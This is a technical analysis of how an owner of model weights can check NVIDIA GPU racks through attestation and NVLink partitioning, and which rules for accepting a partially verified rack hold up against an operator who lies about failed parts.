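A fault in firmware 1.6.0 can make devices drop off the bus when an operator turns the power off and on. NVIDIA's release notes prescribe a system reboot, which ends the virtual machine, so the owner can decide again whether to release the key. NVIDIA fixed the fault in version 1.7.0.

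The devices also need a new attestation when only the virtual machine reboots. The H100 that lripoll96 described had passed attestation the day before, and an owner who kept relying on that result would have missed the failure. Google tells users to set the ready state after every reboot. A startup script could do this automatically, but it should attest the devices first, or it would set a failed GPU to ready before anybody noticed.

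A GPU reset is harder to handle when the virtual machine keeps running. The owner has already released the key, and the virtual machine may still have the decrypted weights in its own memory, so it could load them onto the reset GPU without contacting the owner. Withholding the key no longer helps, so the owner has to rely on the approved software to stop work, attest the whole board and send nothing to the GPU until the board passes. The owner should build these steps into the virtual machine image before first releasing the key.

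If a later check found a revoked certificate, that software could also take the GPUs out of the ready state, erase the weights from the virtual machine's memory and shut down. Google Cloud explains that once a user takes a GPU out of the ready state, only a reboot of the virtual machine brings it back. Google doesn't explain whether jobs already running on the GPUs would stop immediately, so the software should end those jobs itself.

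NVIDIA could revoke a GPU's certificate while the GPU kept working, and the owner wouldn't know until the next attestation. NVIDIA's release notes recommend attesting regularly. An owner who attests every hour, with a new nonce each time, would learn of a revocation within about an hour if the revocation service was up to date. The operator could still read anything a compromised GPU had exposed before then, and the owner can't take back a key it has already released.

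## Can a rack keep working when one of its parts fails to verify?

An NVL72 rack can keep running when one of its GPUs, compute trays or switch trays breaks. If a part still works but fails attestation, somebody has to isolate it before the rest of the rack can run safely. NVIDIA doesn't document a way for a remote model owner to confirm that the part has been isolated.

NVIDIA's rack software finds broken parts by monitoring their NVLink connections, which administrators manage through a program called the NMX-Controller. NVIDIA's *NMX Controller (NMX-C) Documentation* lists health states for GPUs, trays and partitions, all of which describe whether links and routes work. A GPU with altered firmware would therefore count as healthy if its eighteen links worked.

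| | A broken part | A working part that fails attestation |
|---|---|---|
| How the operator finds out | Its links go down | A verifier rejects its evidence |
| Health in NVIDIA's tools | Degraded, unhealthy or without NVLink | Healthy |
| NVLink traffic | Stops or slows | Continues |
| What happens next | The software marks the part and may route around it | Nothing, until an administrator acts |

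The last column is an inference, because NVIDIA doesn't document any connection between attestation results and these health states.

### How a rack runs without a switch tray

Losing a single switch tray used to stop all NVLink traffic in the rack. In the July 2025 edition of its GB200 partition guide, NVIDIA (2025) warned that one failed tray would disconnect every GPU in every partition. Administrators could then use each GPU only on its own.

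By January 2026, NVIDIA had added support for running a rack after one switch tray fails or an administrator removes it, according to *Version 582.16(Windows)* (2026), the release notes for the 580 driver branch. The GPUs keep working "with reduced bandwidth". In November, NVIDIA (2026) still used a 580 driver as its baseline for GB200 racks, though Vera Rubin needs a newer branch.

The rack's wiring makes this possible. Losing a tray and its two switch chips leaves each GPU with sixteen of its eighteen links, and any of them can reach every other GPU. NVIDIA doesn't give the size of the loss, but the link counts imply that each GPU keeps this share of its bandwidth:

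`16 ÷ 18 = 89%`

Each link carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, so a GPU's total would fall from 900 to 800.

NVIDIA hasn't published the recovery sequence either. Its descriptions of the software suggest something like this:

1. The tray stops, and two links go down on every GPU.
2. The NVLink Subnet Manager, which NVIDIA describes as monitoring the network and calculating its routes, detects that two switch chips are missing.
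3. It works out new routes and loads them into the sixteen remaining chips.
4. The GPUs communicate over the links they have left.

According to NVIDIA's 2025 guide, rebooting the switch tray that hosts the controller aborts running programs, and the GPUs need a reset before they can use NVLink again. NVIDIA doesn't specify whether the newer driver avoids this, so an owner should plan for a restart and re-attestation. Support is also limited to one missing tray.

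A switch tray that fails attestation but keeps working doesn't trigger any of these steps, because its links stay up. If the GPUs spread their traffic evenly, about a ninth of the data they exchange passes through that tray. The operator has to power it off or remove it before the rack can treat it as missing.

### What NVLink partitions do

An administrator can cut off a GPU without touching the hardware by changing the rack's NVLink partitions. A GPU can belong to only one partition at a time, and NVIDIA states that GPUs in different partitions have no communication path between them. The Subnet Manager enforces this with partition keys, and only GPUs with the same key can communicate. These keys are probably membership labels rather than encryption keys, because the Subnet Manager comes from InfiniBand, an older networking technology that uses partition keys that way.

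NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* shows how to split a rack in half. The administrator deletes the default partition, which contains all 72 GPUs, and creates two empty ones. They then add 36 GPUs to each, one at a time, and reset them.

An owner's software can read a GPU's partition number through the driver, but it should do so only after a reset, because the number can be wrong before then. In NVIDIA's example, before the reset, the four GPUs in one tray reported partition numbers such as 553811970, which matched neither new partition. GPUs in another tray still reported the number of the deleted partition. Even a correct number identifies only the partition a GPU is in and doesn't show which other GPUs share it.

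The 580 driver also introduced two partition modes, which NVIDIA distinguishes by what happens when a GPU moves:

| Mode | Moving a GPU to another partition |
|---|---|
| Multi-tenancy, the default | The GPU needs a reset |
| Trusted | The GPU can start work without a reset or a service restart |

"Trusted" here presumably means that the operator trusts everyone using the rack, as a company might if all the users were its own staff. It has nothing to do with attestation. A reset clears a GPU's memory, registers and old routing information. Without a reset, a GPU could carry a previous customer's data into a model owner's partition, or carry the owner's data out. A model owner who shares a rack should therefore ask for multi-tenancy mode.

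That mode doesn't stop the operator from adding a GPU to the owner's partition. The reset rule applies to the GPU that moves, so the operator would reset its own GPU and the owner's would keep running. The owner's software might not detect the change.

The operator can also change the partition mode, which is set in Fabric Manager's configuration. A client can rewrite that configuration through the controller's remote interface, and the change takes effect when the controller restarts. NVIDIA's published GPU claims don't include the partition mode, so an owner can't check it in a GPU's attestation result.

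### Does anyone attest the software that sets partitions?

NVIDIA doesn't document any evidence that covers Fabric Manager, the Subnet Manager or the controller while they run. All three come with the switch trays' operating system, according to NVIDIA's *MNNVL User Guide* (2025), and the operator normally turns on the controller on one tray. NVIDIA lists a management controller "for attestation and recovery" in each switch tray. But a tray's signed quotes cover only how it started, and an operator can change a partition without altering any software.

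An owner would instead need signed evidence of the partition's current members, and would need it again after every change.

With NVIDIA's nico management tools, customers can create their own partitions and assign GPUs to them, while the operator sets up the connection to the controller. This gives customers a record of what they asked for, but it doesn't prove that the operator's controller did it or that nobody changed the partition later.

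As on a Blackwell baseboard, NVLink encryption could make an unverified switch tray tolerable for an owner who mainly wants secrecy. But owners don't yet know how a rack's GPUs get their keys, so they can't confirm that the switch trays, or a GPU that somebody adds to the partition, won't get them too.

The tray that runs the controller deserves more caution than the other eight, because an intruder there could change each partition's membership as well as disrupt or study the traffic.

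### When one GPU fails to verify

The operator can move the rejected GPU from the owner's partition to what NVIDIA calls an "out for repair" partition. NVIDIA notes that even a dead GPU stays in its partition until an administrator removes it.

Moving the GPU to a different partition may not isolate it from its neighbor. On a GB200 tray, two GPUs connect directly to each Grace CPU. A feature called Extended GPU Memory lets them use part of that CPU's memory, bypassing a layer of address translation that normally keeps virtual machines apart. NVIDIA warns that this breaks the isolation between two GPUs on the same CPU, even if they are in different partitions. It recommends turning the feature off when a partition includes only some of a tray's GPUs.

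The owner could accept 71 GPUs if the approved software on that tray confirmed that the feature was off. NVIDIA's `nvidia-smi` tool shows the setting for each GPU. But the guide is inconsistent about whether this arrangement works. It recommends a setting for partitions that use one, two or three of a tray's GPUs, but its FAQ says partitions can't share a CPU.

Giving up the whole tray is simpler. That leaves 68 GPUs, a loss of 5.6% instead of the 1.4% from giving up one GPU, but the rack can often run just as many copies of a model. If a model needs eight GPUs, a full rack can run nine copies, and a rack with either 71 or 68 GPUs can run eight. If the model needs four GPUs, the number falls from eighteen to seventeen either way.

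Before accepting the smaller unit, the owner would need valid reports from all the remaining GPUs and proof that the rejected one can't exchange readable data with them. The reports are available, but for the proof the owner would have to rely on the controller's list of partition members. NVIDIA doesn't document a signature that would let an outsider verify that list.

### When one compute tray fails to verify

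A compute tray can fail verification because its operating system isn't the one the owner approved, even if its four GPUs are genuine. Software that the owner has no reason to trust then controls those GPUs. The operator can move all four out of the partition, which again leaves 68.

The owner can do part of this work without the operator's help. Each tray keeps a file of the other trays' network addresses for the IMEX memory-sharing service, and the owner's software can delete the rejected tray's address from that file on the remaining seventeen. NVIDIA advises administrators that the isolation from IMEX and a job scheduler is often sufficient. That seems right for separate teams in one company, but the isolation is weaker against a dishonest operator, who runs the network and could assign a healthy tray's address to the rejected one.

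Replacing the tray creates another risk, which depends on how the administrator defined the partition. NVIDIA describes two methods:

| Partition defined by | If the operator swaps a tray for another in the same slot |
|---|---|
| Location | The new GPUs join the partition automatically |
| GPU identifier | The new GPUs stay out until an administrator adds them |

With a location-based partition, the rack's software would also report the partition as healthy after the swap. The owner could attest 72 GPUs and later be sharing a partition with four that were not among them. Partitions based on GPU identifiers are safer because NVIDIA assigns each identifier when it makes the GPU.

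The default partition normally uses GPU identifiers, but it also adds every newly discovered GPU until an administrator creates or changes a partition. An owner who rents a whole rack should therefore ask for a partition made from a fixed list.

To accept seventeen trays, the owner would need to match that list against the 68 GPU reports. NVIDIA doesn't appear to document how the GPU identifiers in partitions correspond to those in attestation results, so somebody would have to record both for each GPU when installing the rack. The owner would also need evidence about the software on all seventeen trays, which is hard to get on Grace Blackwell for the reasons given earlier.

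### When one switch tray fails to verify

An administrator can't use partitions to avoid a particular switch tray, because every partition in a single rack sends traffic through all nine trays. The only way to isolate a tray is to shut it down or remove it, which leaves all 72 GPUs running with about 89% of their NVLink bandwidth.

The operator may be reluctant to do this in a shared rack because every customer would lose the same bandwidth, including those whose own verifiers had accepted the tray. NVIDIA's 2025 guide also told administrators to delete every partition before starting work on a switch tray. If this is still required, one customer's failed check would interrupt everyone's work, and NVIDIA hasn't explained whether the newer driver makes it unnecessary.

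The disruption could be worse if the rejected tray runs the controller. In the 2025 software, the controller saved partition settings only on its own tray, so a controller started on another tray couldn't recover them. The operator would have to recreate the partitions, and the owner would have to check them again.

The owner's software can check that the switch tray is off by confirming that each GPU has sixteen links up and two down. The driver on each compute tray reports these link states, so the information comes from the owner's own trays instead of the operator's controller. No similar check exists for a rejected compute tray, because its links end at the switches and the owner's GPUs can't detect whether they are up.

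NVIDIA's *Topology and NVLink*, a guide to its monitoring tools, describes link status as the state at a single moment, so the owner's software should keep checking the links and stop work if the missing ones come back.

Two missing links also don't show which tray is shut down, so a dishonest operator could shut down a good tray and leave the rejected one running. The wiring is fixed, so whoever installs the rack could record which links lead to which tray. With that record and valid quotes from the other eight trays, an owner would have reasonably good evidence that the rejected tray is out of use. The compute trays' software would still have to be trustworthy, since it reports the link states.

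### Which smaller unit should an owner accept?

NVIDIA doesn't publish rules for accepting part of a rack, so this comparison is our own analysis. An owner could refuse the rack unless every part passes, accept a smaller unit whose members the operator declares by name, or accept any unit with enough valid parts. A good rule should work even if the operator lies about which parts have failed.

As on a baseboard, an owner can't reliably tell a real failure from a faked one. Even a signed report with the wrong measurements could come from old firmware that the operator installed on purpose. The rule for keeping the rack working therefore has to be safe whether or not the failure is real.

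Suppose the operator has altered the firmware on all four GPUs in tray 7 and wants to use them to read the owner's data. The operator says that tray 7 is broken and sends valid attestation reports from the other 68 GPUs.

| Rule | Example | Result of the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the whole rack | All 72 GPUs must pass | The owner withholds the key |
| Accept a declared smaller unit | These 68 GPUs must pass, and tray 7 must be cut off | The owner loses four GPUs, but the data is safe if the operator really cuts off tray 7 |
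| Accept a minimum number | Any 64 GPUs must pass | The owner releases the key while tray 7 may still be in the partition |

Requiring only a minimum number of parts to verify is the weakest rule because it ignores the parts that don't report. The operator can leave out its altered GPUs every time and still meet the minimum. Raising the minimum to 71 of the 72 GPUs would still allow one altered GPU, which might be all the operator needs. Requiring eight of the nine switch trays has the same flaw because the ninth could still carry traffic.

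Refusing the whole rack when any part fails avoids this problem, because once all 72 GPUs pass, the operator has none left to hide. The rule works only for a customer who rents the entire rack, because someone who rents four trays shares the switches with GPUs that belong to others. It is also expensive, because one faulty part among many can idle the whole rack.

Under this rule, the operator could still falsely report failures until the owner moved to a rack where the operator had prepared a physical attack. Attestation might not reveal a tap on the wires, so the new rack could pass. An owner who sees one rack after another fail should consider changing providers.

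A declared smaller unit wastes less hardware, but the owner has to control how it shrinks. Otherwise, the operator could report one tray after another as broken and sell their GPUs to somebody else. It could also choose which trays remain, perhaps keeping those whose connections are easiest to tap. The agreement between owner and operator should therefore cover a few things:

- The exact GPUs, compute trays and switch trays in the unit.
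- The smallest unit the owner will use, and how many times it may shrink.
- A lower price when parts are missing, so that false reports don't pay.
- New attestation with a new nonce, and new NVLink keys, after every change.

A minimum number is useful here as a limit on size, as long as the owner doesn't treat it as proof of security.

For now, an owner who trusts the operator to set partitions honestly can reasonably accept 68 named GPUs. Otherwise, the owner should insist that all 72 pass, because NVIDIA has published nothing that would prove a rejected GPU or compute tray is out of the partition. Even then, the owner could accept a missing switch tray if the right two links stay down on every GPU.
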